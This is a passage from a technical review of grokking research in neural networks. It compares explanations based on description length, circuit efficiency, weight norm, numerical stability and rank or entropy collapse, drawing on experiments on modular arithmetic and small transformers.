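In Alice's message, the bits in the weights are L(H), the length of the model, which she sends once. I(X; T) is the number of bits that pass through a hidden layer each time the network processes an input, and it appears in neither term of the two-part code. A fall in I(X; T) is therefore not a fall in description length, so the counting argument that links short descriptions to accuracy on unseen pairs doesn't apply to it.

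The Pythia models illustrate how much the choice of quantity matters, because three groups have measured them in different ways.

| Quantity | Size of the models | Change during pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Local learning coefficient of the weights | Up to 6.9 billion weights | Rises |
| QuBD score of the weights | 70 million to 1 billion | Falls, mostly late |
| Information about the current token in the representations | 1.4 billion | Rises, then falls |
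| The same | 6.9 billion | Still rising late in training |

Model size varies across the four rows, which may explain some of the differences. But the first two rows can move in opposite directions even for the same model, because QuBD counts noise that doesn't affect the loss and the learning coefficient ignores it. When training replaces such noise with a regular pattern, the learning coefficient can rise because the pattern takes bits to describe, while the QuBD score can fall because there is less noise.

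## What pushes a network towards a simpler solution

Once a network has memorised its training pairs, its training loss is close to zero, so reducing that loss further seems unlikely to explain a later fall in complexity. The usual explanation is weight decay, which controls the timing of grokking in many networks. However, weight decay acts on the weight norm, not on description length, and some networks generalise while their norm grows.

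Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so even a small training loss can still affect the weights. Suppose a network for addition mod 113 gets every training pair right and scores the correct answer 8 higher than each of the 112 wrong ones. The loss is then 0.037 nats. Doubling all the scores changes no answers but cuts the loss to about 0.00001. Larger weights usually give larger scores, so the training loss pushes the weights up while weight decay pulls them down. Varma, Shah and colleagues based their account of grokking on this balance in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023).

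### Circuit efficiency

"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" defines a circuit as a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into scores. The paper assumes that a network can contain a memorising circuit and a generalising one, both of which fit the training data. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces the same scores with a smaller weight norm. If the generalising circuit is more efficient, training can lower the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorising one. If training also builds the generalising circuit more slowly, the network groks: it memorises first and generalises later.

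Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one right on all pairs and one right only on the training pairs. Training could adjust only their strengths, w_G for the generalising table and w_M for the memorising one. At full strength the tables had norms P_G = 1 and P_M = 2, and the generalising table started at a disadvantage that made its strength grow slowly. With these settings, the simulation grokked. When P_G was 4 instead of 1, the generalising table's strength never grew. When both tables' strengths could grow equally fast, the test loss fell immediately.

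The final balance depends on how scores grow with weights. If multiplying every weight by c multiplies the scores by c^κ, the cost from weight decay is proportional to

w_G^(2/κ) P_G² + w_M^(2/κ) P_M².

The two tables agree on the training pairs, so the training loss depends only on the sum w_G + w_M, and the best split minimises this cost for a given sum. For κ below 2, each strength is proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). The simulation used κ = 1.2, which gives an exponent of −3 and makes the generalising table eight times as strong as the memorising one. For κ of 2 or more, the best split gives all the strength to the more efficient table. A ReLU network without added constants has κ equal to its number of layers, which suggests that one circuit should end up with all the strength. But real circuits share weights and don't give identical scores, so this prediction is only rough.

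In one of Varma and colleagues' transformers, the norm peaked by about step 200, when the network had already fitted its training pairs. From then to step 1,500, the norm fell while the scores from both circuits grew. They suggest that training was removing irrelevant weights during this period. The test loss began to drop only at step 3,500. They could separate the two circuits' scores only approximately, but the run suggests that the norm can fall for over a thousand steps before the network starts to discard its memorised answers.

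### The critical size of the training set

Efficiency depends on the number of training pairs, D. A memorising circuit has to store every additional pair, so the norm it needs for a given score, P_M(D), grows with D. A generalising circuit already gets the new pair right, so P_G stays the same. With only a handful of pairs, memorising should need less norm. The two are equally efficient at a critical size, D_crit, where

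P_M(D_crit) = P_G.

For example, if each memorised pair added the same amount m to the squared norm, P_M² would be mD and D_crit would be P_G²/m. The strength of weight decay scales the penalty on both circuits equally, so it should not affect D_crit.

Varma and colleagues tested these predictions mainly on addition mod 113. They trained networks on random answers to get ones that only memorise. To get networks that only generalise, they used large training sets and checked that over 95% of the size of the scores came from the kind of waves Nanda and colleagues had found. As D grew, the memorising networks needed more norm to produce the same scores, but the generalising networks did not. Efficiency also varied a lot between random starts, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than some of the generalising ones.

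The theory also predicted that a network could lose its ability to generalise, which is called ungrokking. When networks trained on the full table were then trained on only a small part of it, their test accuracy collapsed if that part was below a certain size. This threshold was almost the same for every strength of weight decay. The theory also suggested that a network trained on close to the critical amount of data might settle on a mixture of the two circuits, which is called semi-grokking. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended with middling test accuracy, and one reached 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully.

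Ungrokking is strong evidence for the theory because few other accounts would predict it. The network starts with the general rule, and training on a smaller set replaces that rule even though nothing in the set contradicts it. Ungrokking also fits poorly with the idea that weight decay selects short descriptions. At 6.82 bits per answer, a lookup table is longer than the 160-bit rule once it holds 24 pairs. The smallest training sets in the ungrokking runs had 390 pairs, whose answers take about 2,660 bits, yet the networks went back to memorising. Weight decay appears to favour whichever solution needs a smaller norm in a particular architecture, which is also the shorter program only when the training set is large enough.

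The critical dataset size, D_crit, also depends on the weights a network starts from. Networks reached about 70% test accuracy with some 2,000 training pairs when they started from random weights, but with only 800 to 1,000 when they started from a solution that had already grokked. Varma and colleagues therefore call D_crit oversimplified. Their theory also does not explain why the generalising circuit develops more slowly, and they consider it incomplete because grokking can happen without weight decay.

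### Drift among solutions that fit

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, derived the delay mathematically without assuming separate circuits. They describe training as a smooth flow,

dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw,

where w is the list of weights, F the training loss and λ the strength of weight decay. When λ is small, the first term dominates until the network reaches a set of weights where ∇F is zero. In a network with many spare weights, these solutions form a connected surface. Weight decay then moves the network along the surface towards a smaller norm. The speed of this drift is proportional to λ, so it takes a time of order 1/λ.

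A model with two weights shows both phases. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on one example, where x₁ = x₂ = 1 and the answer is 2. Every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits perfectly. Training from (4, 0) quickly reduces both weights by the same amount, to near (3, −1). After that, only the difference w₁ − w₂ changes much, and it shrinks as 4e^(−λt). With λ = 0.001, the difference takes about 700 units of time to halve. The weights end up near (1, 1), the solution with the smallest norm.

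Whether this drift improves predictions depends on the true rule. If the rule is x₁ + x₂, the model generalises late, as in grokking. If it is 2x₁, the weights pass through the correct values, (2, 0), and then drift on to incorrect ones. Boursier and colleagues state that their theorem concerns optimisation and doesn't by itself imply improvement on unseen data.

In one of their experiments, a smaller norm did come with a simpler solution. They hid half the entries of a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 and trained a product of two smaller matrices, which could have rank up to ten, to fit the rest. The training loss dropped almost at once, but the product had too many large singular values. From about time 100, all but three of them decayed towards zero, and by about time 10,000 the product matched the hidden matrix. The norm and the rank are linked in this model because, for a given product, the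 smallest possible squared norm of the two factors is twice the sum of the product's singular values. In a second experiment, a network of 100 ReLU neurons fitted ten points on a curve and then slowly lost most of its kinks.

The theorem does not cover the standard grokking experiment. It assumes that the weights stay bounded without weight decay, but with cross-entropy loss they can grow without limit once the network gets every training example right. It also excludes ReLU networks, so the second experiment only illustrates it. The assumptions suit regression with smooth functions, where Boursier and colleagues know of no case of grokking without weight decay.

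Other penalties also produce a slow second phase. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) proves that for a wide class of penalties the delay is proportional to 1/(αβ), where α is the step size and β the strength of the penalty. One example is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours solutions with many zeros. In the two-weight model, an ℓ1 penalty moves the weights from (3, −1) to about (2, 0) and stops there, although (1, 1) has a smaller ordinary norm.

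A fully connected network trained on 40% of the table for addition mod 97 grokked whether the penalty was the ordinary norm, the ℓ1 norm or the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). With the ℓ1 penalty, the ordinary norm grew even though the network generalised. The penalty was making the weights sparser, so the solution may well have become easier to describe despite its larger ordinary norm.

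The choice of norm can determine whether a solution that fits the training data also generalises. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (Kur, Rugina and colleagues, 2026) studies linear regression with far more features than examples, where only a few features matter. It uses a family of norms with one adjustable constant. When the constant is on one side of a threshold, minimising the norm recovers the true weights, but on the other side the solution is no better than setting every weight to zero, even though both solutions fit the training data essentially perfectly.

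### Holding the norm fixed

These theories describe how the norm falls, but testing its role directly requires controlling it. *Omnigrok* held a transformer's norm constant at a reduced value, and training and test accuracy then rose almost together. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay at several fixed norms.

They first trained small fully connected networks freely on addition mod 59 and recorded the norm when test accuracy reached 90%. The norm was between 54.8 and 56.4 whether the training set contained 30% or 65% of the table. But it fell from about 63 to about 49 when weight decay was raised from 0.3 to 3. A norm that varies this much with the training settings can't measure how complicated modular addition is.

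They then repeated the training with 40% of the table. After memorisation, they rescaled all the weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of the norm at which the free runs grokked. Each median below comes from 16 random starts.

| Held norm, relative to free training | Median steps to grok, learning rate 0.001 | Median steps to grok, learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
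| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The network grokked at every norm tested. A few of the slowest runs at a norm of 1.30 had not finished by the limit of 30,000 steps, but all the runs did when Truong and colleagues extended the limit. From 0.85 to 1.25, the delay was close to

T ∝ e^(7.6ρ),

where ρ is the relative norm. A norm 10% of the free-run value higher therefore roughly doubles the delay. Beyond that range the delay grew more slowly. Rescaling the weights once and then releasing them had little effect, because training soon restored the usual norm.

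In this experiment, weight decay shrinks all the weight matrices by the same factor, and rescaling the weights to a constant norm immediately undoes this. The only remaining effect is a change of about 0.1% in the relative size of each update at the lower learning rate. The networks still grokked with a constant norm and almost no effective weight decay, so generalisation doesn't require a falling norm.

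Circuit efficiency can still explain why networks with a fixed weight norm generalised. Such a network can't reduce its loss by enlarging all its weights, but it can reduce it by moving norm from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one. The long delays at high norms might come from weak gradients, since larger weights make the network's predictions more confident and leave less loss to remove. However, AdamW partly compensates for small gradients, and Truong and colleagues have not derived the exponential law from theory.

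The speed-up at low norms was no greater than stronger weight decay would give. The slowdown at high norms is better evidence that the norm itself matters, because weight decay can't produce those conditions. The law also held for three other moduli (41, 53 and 71) with nearly the same exponent. On the smallest task, mod 31, networks held at 0.85 did not grok within the time allowed, so a norm can also be too low.

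The law depends on the architecture. In a one-layer attention model the exponent was about 15, so the same increase in norm multiplied the delay by nearly five. That model had no layer normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal activity to a standard size. With layer normalisation, much of the weight norm no longer affects the scores, and holding parts of it fixed had only a weak effect on the delay. So the weight norm can set the timescale of grokking when it also sets the size of the network's outputs.

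### Generalising while the norm grows

Many networks on these tasks never grok without weight decay. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traced much of this failure to rounding errors. Computing cross-entropy involves adding up the exponentials of all the scores, and 32-bit arithmetic loses any term smaller than about a ten-millionth of the largest. Once the correct score leads the others by about 17, the terms for the wrong answers are lost, the computed loss is exactly zero, and the correct score gets no further gradient.

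Networks reach this point because scaling up the scores is an easy way to lower the loss. Prieto and colleagues found that after memorisation the updates increasingly pointed in the direction of the weights, so training mostly scaled up the solution the network already had. They replaced the exponential with a function called StableMax, which grows only linearly for positive scores. Fully connected networks trained on 40% of the table for addition mod 113 had stayed at chance with the usual loss, but with StableMax they grokked without regularisation, and their weight norm increased substantially.

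They also designed a training rule, ⊥Grad, that removes the part of each gradient pointing along the current weights. In the rule's basic form, every step is at right angles to the weights, so by Pythagoras' theorem their norm can never fall. A transformer trained this way on subtraction mod 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no initial period of overfitting. On this account, weight decay helps mainly because it counteracts the growth of the scores and so stops useful gradients from vanishing.

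These results show that grokking doesn't require a falling norm, but efficiency may still play a part. Efficiency depends on the norm needed for a given score. In a ReLU network with three layers of weights and no added constants, doubling every weight doubles the norm but multiplies the scores by eight. The norm can therefore grow while the norm per unit of score falls. Prieto and colleagues cite a proof by Lyu and Li that in such networks, training on cross-entropy keeps increasing the lead of the correct score relative to the norm, even after training accuracy reaches 100%. Rounding errors can stop this process early. StableMax changes the loss, so the proof doesn't directly explain the StableMax runs, but it shows how training could favour efficient solutions without weight decay.

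*When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) also reports grokking with no weight decay and a rising norm. The authors trained a transformer until it grokked arithmetic mod 113, then trained a second one on arithmetic mod 107, both to give the correct answers and to match the first network's output probabilities. The second network generalised with as little as 20% of the mod 107 table, where ordinary training failed even after 30,000 steps. This is weaker evidence about what simplifies a network, because the first network's outputs carry information about a solution that already generalises. Without those outputs, a network trained on 30% of the table with no weight decay did not grok in 15,000 steps.

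In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) compare memorisation to cooling a liquid so fast that it freezes into a disordered glass, and grokking to the glass slowly settling into a more stable state. Their optimiser, WanD, uses a method from molecular simulation that pushes a system away from states it has already visited. On modular addition, networks trained with WanD took about as long to generalise as those trained with AdamW, but with almost no delay between memorisation and generalisation. WanD often found generalising solutions with a high norm, without explicit regularisation.

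They also estimated the volume of weight settings that give each combination of training loss and test accuracy, for a one-layer transformer on arithmetic mod 67. At a given low training loss, settings that generalised took up far more volume than those that ordinary training passed through while memorising. They found no low-volume bottleneck between the two. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) points out that these volumes don't describe the training dynamics directly, and that the glass account attributes the delay to slow movement once the gradients are weak. So a network could take a long time to reach the generalising solutions even though they are plentiful and there is no bottleneck on the way to them.

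### Description length with a growing norm

The function a network computes can become simpler even as the network's norm rises. The bound on test error implies that a memorising network's function has become simpler by the time the network gets every pair right, regardless of its norm.

None of the studies in which the norm rose seems to have tracked a description length, such as compressed file size, during training, so it remains open whether the weights also become easier to describe. Notsawo and colleagues came closer by tracking several norms, but a norm doesn't measure description length in bits. De Mello Koch and Ghosh trained without weight decay in their main runs, but they tracked mutual information, which isn't a description length either.

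The volumes that Zhang and colleagues estimated come closest to a description length. In a code based on volume, the generalising solutions as a group take fewer bits to specify. But the estimates compare whole regions of possible weights, within limits that the experimenters set for each layer. They don't give the description length of a particular high-norm network or show when that length changed.

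An experimenter could measure complexity during a StableMax run by compressing the weights at intervals with the method that DeMoss and colleagues used, but the growing norm would complicate the result. A rounding error that reduces all the scores by a tenth raises the cross-entropy loss by about 0.25 nats when the correct score leads by 5, but has almost no effect when it leads by 50. The method could therefore round the weights more coarsely as the scores grew, and the compressed file would shrink even if the network hadn't found a simpler solution. To avoid this, the experimenter could rescale the scores to the same average lead before each measurement, and compare the result with a network that memorises random answers while its norm grows.

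## Whether simplification comes first, and whether it is a cause

If simplification causes grokking, it should begin before generalisation does, and making a network simplify sooner should make it generalise sooner. Researchers tested both predictions in 2026 and reached opposite conclusions. Mehendale and Chopra call compression a signature of grokking, not its cause. In *How to Tame Grokking* (2026), Kazanskii found that networks simplified before they generalised in every setting tried, and that a penalty encouraging simplification made some of them grok up to 52 times sooner. Much of the disagreement about timing comes from how each study dates the two events, but the disagreement about causes is harder to resolve.

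### Effective rank in 29 transformers

Mehendale and Chopra trained one-layer transformers on addition mod 97. They trained 15 networks from different random starts, chose a way to time compression, and then trained 15 more to check it. One of the first 15 never grokked, leaving 29. Every 250 training steps, they measured the effective rank of the matrix that feeds each transformer's 512 hidden neurons.

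The effective rank of this matrix falls twice. The first fall is unrelated to grokking. The random starting weights spread over all directions, and weight decay shrinks them to 2% of their initial size by step 4,000. This alone lowers the effective rank to about 60% of its initial value. Mehendale and Chopra therefore timed only the second fall, after step 4,000.

That later fall was steepest an average of 905 steps after the onset, and the steepest point came after the onset in 27 of the 29 networks. The onsets ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000, and the steepest point shifted with them almost one for one (a correlation of 0.99), although every network had memorised its training pairs by step 250. The fall is therefore associated with generalisation, not with memorisation or the length of training. In the 15 networks used as a check, the lag averaged 850 steps, close to the 964 in the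 original group.

For causation, the start of the fall in complexity matters more than its steepest point. The fall began 1,888 steps before the onset on average, and 37% of it took place before the onset. But test accuracy was already about 34% when the fall began, and had passed 10% in 28 of the 29 networks. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression doesn't begin before test accuracy starts to rise. This conclusion depends a little on their rule for the start, which requires the decrease to reach a fifth of its peak rate and so excludes any slower decline before that.

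They also tracked the circular mechanism that Nanda and colleagues had found. The loss computed from the key frequencies alone had completed half its fall 1,966 steps before the onset, so the network had learned much of the general rule by the time the rank began to fall. The loss without the key frequencies, which rises as the memorised answers fade, had completed half its rise 1,026 steps before the onset. The fall in rank therefore seems to accompany the removal of memorised answers.

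In the seven transformers that memorised their training pairs and never grokked, the later fall was 15 to 23% instead of 60%. Six of them had weaker weight decay, so only one is a like-for-like control. A comparison at step 10,000 is more convincing because all the networks in it had the same weight decay and training time. Networks past their onset needed 43 directions to account for 99% of the matrix's squared size, those that would grok later needed 77, and the one that never grokked needed 84. Weight decay and training time alone therefore don't produce the low rank.

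### A falling rank without simplification

Mehendale and Chopra also trained fully connected networks with 128 hidden neurons, 15 on each of three tasks. In all 45, the effective rank of the first layer began to fall only after the onset. For addition mod 97, the delay averaged 6,367 steps. The rank fell by about 1% in five networks trained on random answers, compared with about 10% in those that grokked.

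The effective rank fell because the strongest directions grew, so the fall is not evidence of late simplification. Between steps 20,000 and 100,000, the largest singular value roughly doubled, while the weakest 63 directions stayed about the same size. Effective rank depends on relative strengths, so it can drop even when no direction has disappeared. Stronger weight decay limited this growth, so the rank fell less, by 0.5% at the strongest setting compared with 14.9% without weight decay.

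Mehendale and Chopra traced the growth to a small constant in AdamW that normally only prevents division by zero. Late in training, the gradients become so small that this constant dominates, and AdamW then behaves like ordinary gradient descent with a very large step size. When they increased the constant a hundredfold, the rank no longer fell, but test accuracy stayed at 100%.

Simplification can also be measured by keeping only the k strongest directions of a matrix and finding the smallest k that preserves 99% of test accuracy. In the fully connected networks, this number fell from about 110 at the onset to 65 at step 20,000. But over the same period, the typical lead of the correct answer's score over the highest wrong score grew from 0.105 to 0.47. If dropping directions shifts each of the two scores by 0.06, it can reverse a lead of 0.1 but not one of 0.47. The smallest k can therefore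 fall even if the outputs depend on as many directions as before.

To avoid this, Mehendale and Chopra counted the directions needed to keep the outputs themselves within 10% of their original values. In the fully connected networks, this count stayed at about 122 from before the onset to step 20,000, slightly above the 116 for an untrained network. Compressed file size has the same weakness as the accuracy count.

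In the transformers, the output count did fall, from 27–53 directions (depending on the matrix) to 8–13. A grokked network's input table concentrated on about four frequencies, which account for eight directions. In three of the four matrices, the count had fallen halfway by 740 to 960 steps before the onset. Test accuracy was around 60% at that halfway point, so by this measure simplification happens during the rise in accuracy.

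Grokking doesn't always end in a low-rank solution, though. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports that networks trained on several modular tasks at once needed matrices of full rank (128) and failed at rank 64. Such a solution could still have a short description, as the identity matrix does despite having full rank.

### Forcing low rank from the start

To test whether low rank causes grokking, Mehendale and Chopra limited the rank of a matrix W throughout training. They wrote W as a product AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows, so W has at most r independent directions. If low rank causes grokking, then grokking should start earlier under this limit, provided r is large enough for the final solution.

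However, writing W as AB changes training even when r is large enough to allow full rank. The gradient for A depends on B, and vice versa, which changes the effective step size in each direction. Weight decay also acts on A and B instead of W, which favours low rank even without a cap on rank, as in Boursier and colleagues' matrix experiment. In the fully connected network, factorising W was enough to move the onset from step 12,483 to step 1,667.

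With a cap of 32 directions, the same network reached its onset at step 4,133. This took two and a half times as long as in the uncapped network written as AB, which is the right control because it differs only in the cap. The capped network grokked three times sooner than the ordinary network, but this doesn't show that low rank helped, because those two networks also differ in whether they are written as AB.

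In the transformer, the rewriting slowed grokking instead. Each row below covers five runs, and the average onset includes only the runs that grokked.

| Matrix written as AB | Highest rank allowed | Runs that grokked | Average onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no cap | 5 | 10,500 |
| Input to the hidden neurons | 128 (no cap) | 5 | 14,100 |
| Input to the hidden neurons | 32 | 5 | 14,350 |
| Input to the hidden neurons | 24 | 4 | 16,312 |
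| Input to the hidden neurons | 16 | 3 | 16,417 |
| Input to the hidden neurons | 8 | 1 | 12,500 |
| Table of input symbols | 128 (no cap) | 5 | 18,050 |
| Table of input symbols | 32 | 1 | 15,750 |
| Table of input symbols | 24 | 4 | 16,312 |
| Table of input symbols | 16 | 0 | none |
| Table of input symbols | 8 | 0 | none |

The final solutions use about 13 directions of the matrix that feeds the hidden neurons and about 8 of the input table, and most of these caps are high enough to allow that. But none of the sufficiently high caps on the matrix made grokking start earlier on average, and caps on the input table stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking.

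These results count against low rank as the cause, but five runs per cap can't rule out a moderate effect. The onsets vary so much that the 95% interval for the effect of a cap of 32 on the hidden neurons' input extends from about 7,000 steps sooner to 7,500 later. Some of the failures may also be delays, because the standard runs stopped at step 25,000 and the uncapped AB networks for the input table already took 18,050 steps on average. Oddly, four of five runs failed with a cap of 32 on the input table, but only one failed with the tighter cap of 24.

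A cap from step 0 also differs from natural compression. A network might need spare directions to find the general rule and benefit from losing them later. The uncapped AB version of the fully connected network fits this idea. Its effective rank rose from 77 at about step 330 to 106 at the onset and fell only afterwards, so the fastest networks were gaining rank as they learned to generalise.

Mehendale and Chopra also tried a penalty on the singular values, which doesn't require writing W as a product. In the fully connected network, the penalty lowered the effective rank before the onset from 116 to about 79, but delayed the onset from step 12,700 to step 16,200. This is weaker evidence than the transformer caps, because the fully connected solution uses most of its directions and low rank may not suit it.

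### A penalty that speeds grokking up

Kazanskii measured the network's hidden representations instead of its weights. A hidden representation is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one input, and the lists for all the inputs form a cloud of points. If μ₁, μ₂, … are the variances of the cloud along its main directions, its effective dimensionality is

D = (μ₁ + μ₂ + …)² / (μ₁² + μ₂² + …).

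Ten equal variances, with zero in every other direction, give D = 10.

Kazanskii trained fully connected networks and small transformers on 30% of the table for addition mod 97, division mod 97 and permutations of five objects. He dated the collapse to the first step at which D in the deepest hidden layer fell below half its initial value. For addition in the fully connected network, the collapse came between about steps 15,000 and 25,000, and grokking between about steps 250,000 and 500,000. The collapse came first in every run that grokked, but this doesn't show how often it happens in runs that never grok.

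The penalty, GeomDR, leaves the d largest variances alone and adds the sum of the rest to the loss. It starts after a period of ordinary training, usually 1,000 or 2,000 steps. With the best settings, the average time to grok in the fully connected network fell from 362,100 to 6,900 steps on addition, from 330,900 to 8,400 on division, and from 300,200 to 12,800 on permutations. The transformers grokked only 1.5 to 2 times faster. Each average covers five runs. One addition run without the penalty never grokked, and Kazanskii counted it as 500,000 steps. Leaving it out still gives a speed-up of about 47 times.

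This is the strongest evidence that simplification can bring grokking forward, because Kazanskii changed the representations and the timing changed with them. But pushing the dimensionality lower did not speed grokking up further. In ten runs per setting, addition took about 7,000 steps to grok whether the penalty spared 16 directions or 64. Sparing only 2, 4 or 8 made grokking slower (15,000 to 18,000 steps) and less consistent. Kazanskii suggests that the speed-up comes from suppressing surplus directions, not from reaching a particular dimensionality.

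The speed-up may come partly from smaller activity rather than from a lower D. Halving every activation in a layer cuts the penalty to a quarter and leaves D unchanged, so training can reduce the penalty partly by shrinking activity. Smaller activity in the last hidden layer means smaller output scores, and Prieto and colleagues found that growing scores can hold up grokking. A penalty on the total variance, applied to all directions, would show how much of the speed-up comes from smaller activity.

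The comparison also favours the penalty because Kazanskii tried 25 combinations of penalty strength and schedule for each task in the fully connected networks, but only one setting for ordinary training. On permutations, a weaker penalty than the best one took an average of 176,500 steps, and two of its ten runs never grokked. The ordinary runs also used fairly weak weight decay. When Mehendale and Chopra increased weight decay tenfold in a fully connected network trained with cross-entropy, the onset moved from step 10,100 to 2,300. Tuning the weight decay might therefore recover part of the 52-fold gain, though probably not all of it.

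On addition, the penalty worked best when it began between steps 2,000 and 4,000, and starting it at step 500 tripled the average time to grok. This supports the idea that a network needs its spare directions early in training, which would partly explain why capping rank from step 0 didn't help.

### Mixing representations

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, by Truong and colleagues, also examines hidden representations. The experiments used a one-layer transformer and 20% of the table for addition mod 97. They measured the entropy of the shares μᵢ/(μ₁ + μ₂ + …), divided by its largest possible value. This fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 when test accuracy reached 99%. With 128 directions, that is a drop from about 44 effective directions to 19.

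The paper's critical threshold for the entropy, 0.609, is the average entropy at the moment of grokking. Some runs should therefore still be above it when they grok, although the paper says the entropy crosses it before every run groks. In a repeat with five runs, three were still above it at grokking. The reported lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different rule, which dates the collapse to the first time the entropy drops by more than 0.05 within five measurements, or 1,000 steps. By this rule, the collapse came before grokking in all ten main runs, but in only five of ten runs on permutations of five objects. The paper attributes this to the permutation runs grokking quickly, which left little time to detect a drop using a 1,000-step window.

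The entropy can also collapse without grokking. In a fully connected network on addition mod 41, it fell from 0.76 to 0.15 while test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. The paper suggests that the architecture isn't suited to the task, but Kazanskii, Truong and Mehendale and Chopra all trained fully connected networks that grokked modular addition, so the training settings are a more likely reason.

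To test causation, the experimenters replaced each hidden representation zᵢ during training with 0.9zᵢ + 0.1zⱼ, where j is another example in the same batch. All ten networks still grokked, but about 5,000 steps later on average. The experimenters then repeated the mixing in 30 runs while rescaling the weights to match the norm of ordinary runs, and 28 grokked, on average 8,304 steps later than the ordinary ones. A delay this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.00005), and a change in the weight norm can't explain it.

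It is less clear that the mixing works through entropy. If the two examples are unrelated, mixing multiplies every variance by the same factor, 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the shares and the entropy stay the same. Since mixing doesn't directly keep the entropy high, it must have changed what the network learned. Plausibly, it made the rule harder to learn, because a tenth of each representation now comes from an example that usually has a different answer. Slower learning would delay both the collapse and the onset, without either causing the other.

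Like rank caps, the rescaling needs its own control, because it may slow grokking by itself. The delay was longer with rescaling than without it. Runs with rescaling but no mixing would show whether rescaling alone causes a delay. The paper calls its evidence interventional rather than fully causal, and lists altered gradients among the side effects its experiments couldn't rule out.

### Different dates for the same fall

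The longest lag after generalisation comes from Truong's study of when compression ends. Truong trained fully connected networks on addition and multiplication mod 59, with six runs at each of several fixed weight norms, and defined the onset of generalisation as 90% test accuracy. Truong counted compression as finished when the effective rank of the input table had completed 90% of the fall that remained after the onset. This took a median of 18,000 further steps for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as the networks had needed to reach the onset. Because the measurement starts at the onset, it could not have given an earlier date, and it doesn't show when compression began.

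| Study and network | What falls | Event | Onset | Timing of the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehendale and Chopra, transformer | Rank of weights | Start of the later fall | 95% | 1,888 steps before |
| The same | Rank of weights | Steepest fall | 95% | 905 steps after |
| The same, fully connected | Rank of weights | Drop below 99% of the peak value | 95% | 6,367 steps after |
| Truong, fully connected | Rank of input table | 90% of the remaining fall | 90% | 17,000 to 18,000 steps after |
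| *Spectral Entropy Collapse*, transformer | Entropy of representations | Rapid drop | 99% | 1,020 steps before |
| Kazanskii, fully connected | Dimensionality of representations | Half the initial value | 99.9%, sustained | Over 200,000 steps before |

The transformer results fit a single sequence: complexity starts to fall one or two thousand steps before accuracy is nearly perfect, and falls fastest soon afterwards. The apparent conflict comes partly from how onset is defined. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, test accuracy rose from about 60% to 95% in less than 1,000 steps. If accuracy rose about as fast in the entropy experiments, a collapse 1,020 steps before accuracy reached 99% would fall in the middle of the rise.

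Kazanskii's criterion is much stricter. Test accuracy must exceed 99.9% of training accuracy at ten checks in a row, so a network that gets seven of the roughly 6,590 unseen pairs wrong doesn't yet count as having grokked. Brief dips in test accuracy can delay the recorded grokking step until long after the main rise. The steps at which test accuracy first passed 10%, 50% and 95% would show how much of the gap of over 200,000 steps comes from the criterion.

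The starting point for measuring the fall matters as much. When Mehendale and Chopra measure from step 0, 68% of the fall in the rank of the hidden neurons' input matrix happens before the onset. When they measure from step 4,000, after the random starting weights have decayed, 37% does. A rule based on the initial value can therefore pick up a decline that happens in every network. They found that, with an early baseline, a measure of how concentrated the singular values are gave a warning before the onset in all 14 grokking transformers tested, but also gave false alarms in all seven that never grokked.

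Something similar may have happened in Kazanskii's networks. Kazanskii describes the dimensionality as staying high for most of training and collapsing sharply near grokking, but dates the collapse to no more than a tenth of the way to grokking. The collapse described and the collapse dated are very unlikely to be the same event. The dating rule, which looks for a fall to half the initial value, probably detects an earlier decline, perhaps linked to memorisation.

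Representations and weights can also simplify at different times. If a layer's inputs span only ten directions, its weighted sums span at most ten, even if its weight matrix has full rank. Mehendale and Chopra found that attention in their transformers wrote to almost the same few directions that the next layer read from, and that this was equally true in networks that never grokked. But this distinction can't explain everything, because in a set of transformers where Truong logged both, the representations, like the weights, were still more complex at the onset than at the end of training.

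The architecture also changes the timing. In a transformer without layer normalisation, Truong found that 87% of the total fall in the input table's rank had occurred by the onset. Adding only layer normalisation reduced this to 25%. These experiments used few runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Truong suspected that layer normalisation delays compression by making the network insensitive to the scale of its inputs, and set the criteria for a test in advance. When only the scale of the input vectors was normalised, 90% of the fall had occurred by the onset, so Truong rejected the explanation.

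### Generalising without compressing

One of Truong's settings produced networks that generalised without compressing their input tables. At the lowest fixed norm for addition, accuracy levelled off near 99%, while the effective rank of the table stayed at about 42 for 200,000 steps. In the other settings, the rank typically ended near 7.5. Truong excludes this case from the timing analysis because the networks never generalised fully, but they did meet the 95% accuracy threshold for grokking. Compressing the input table therefore isn't necessary for nearly perfect accuracy, although these networks may have simplified elsewhere.

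Xu (2026), in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, tested whether a network needs continued compression to keep a rule it has learned. The task was to read a sequence of opening and closing brackets and give the number still open at each position. A small transformer grokked this from 50 training sequences. Xu then continued training from the same point with different amounts of weight decay. With weight decay unchanged, test accuracy was 98.2%. Without it, accuracy was 97.3%, even though the weight norm ended at 40.4 instead of 15.3. The network kept the rule after Xu removed weight decay, but none of Xu's runs learned the rule without weight decay.

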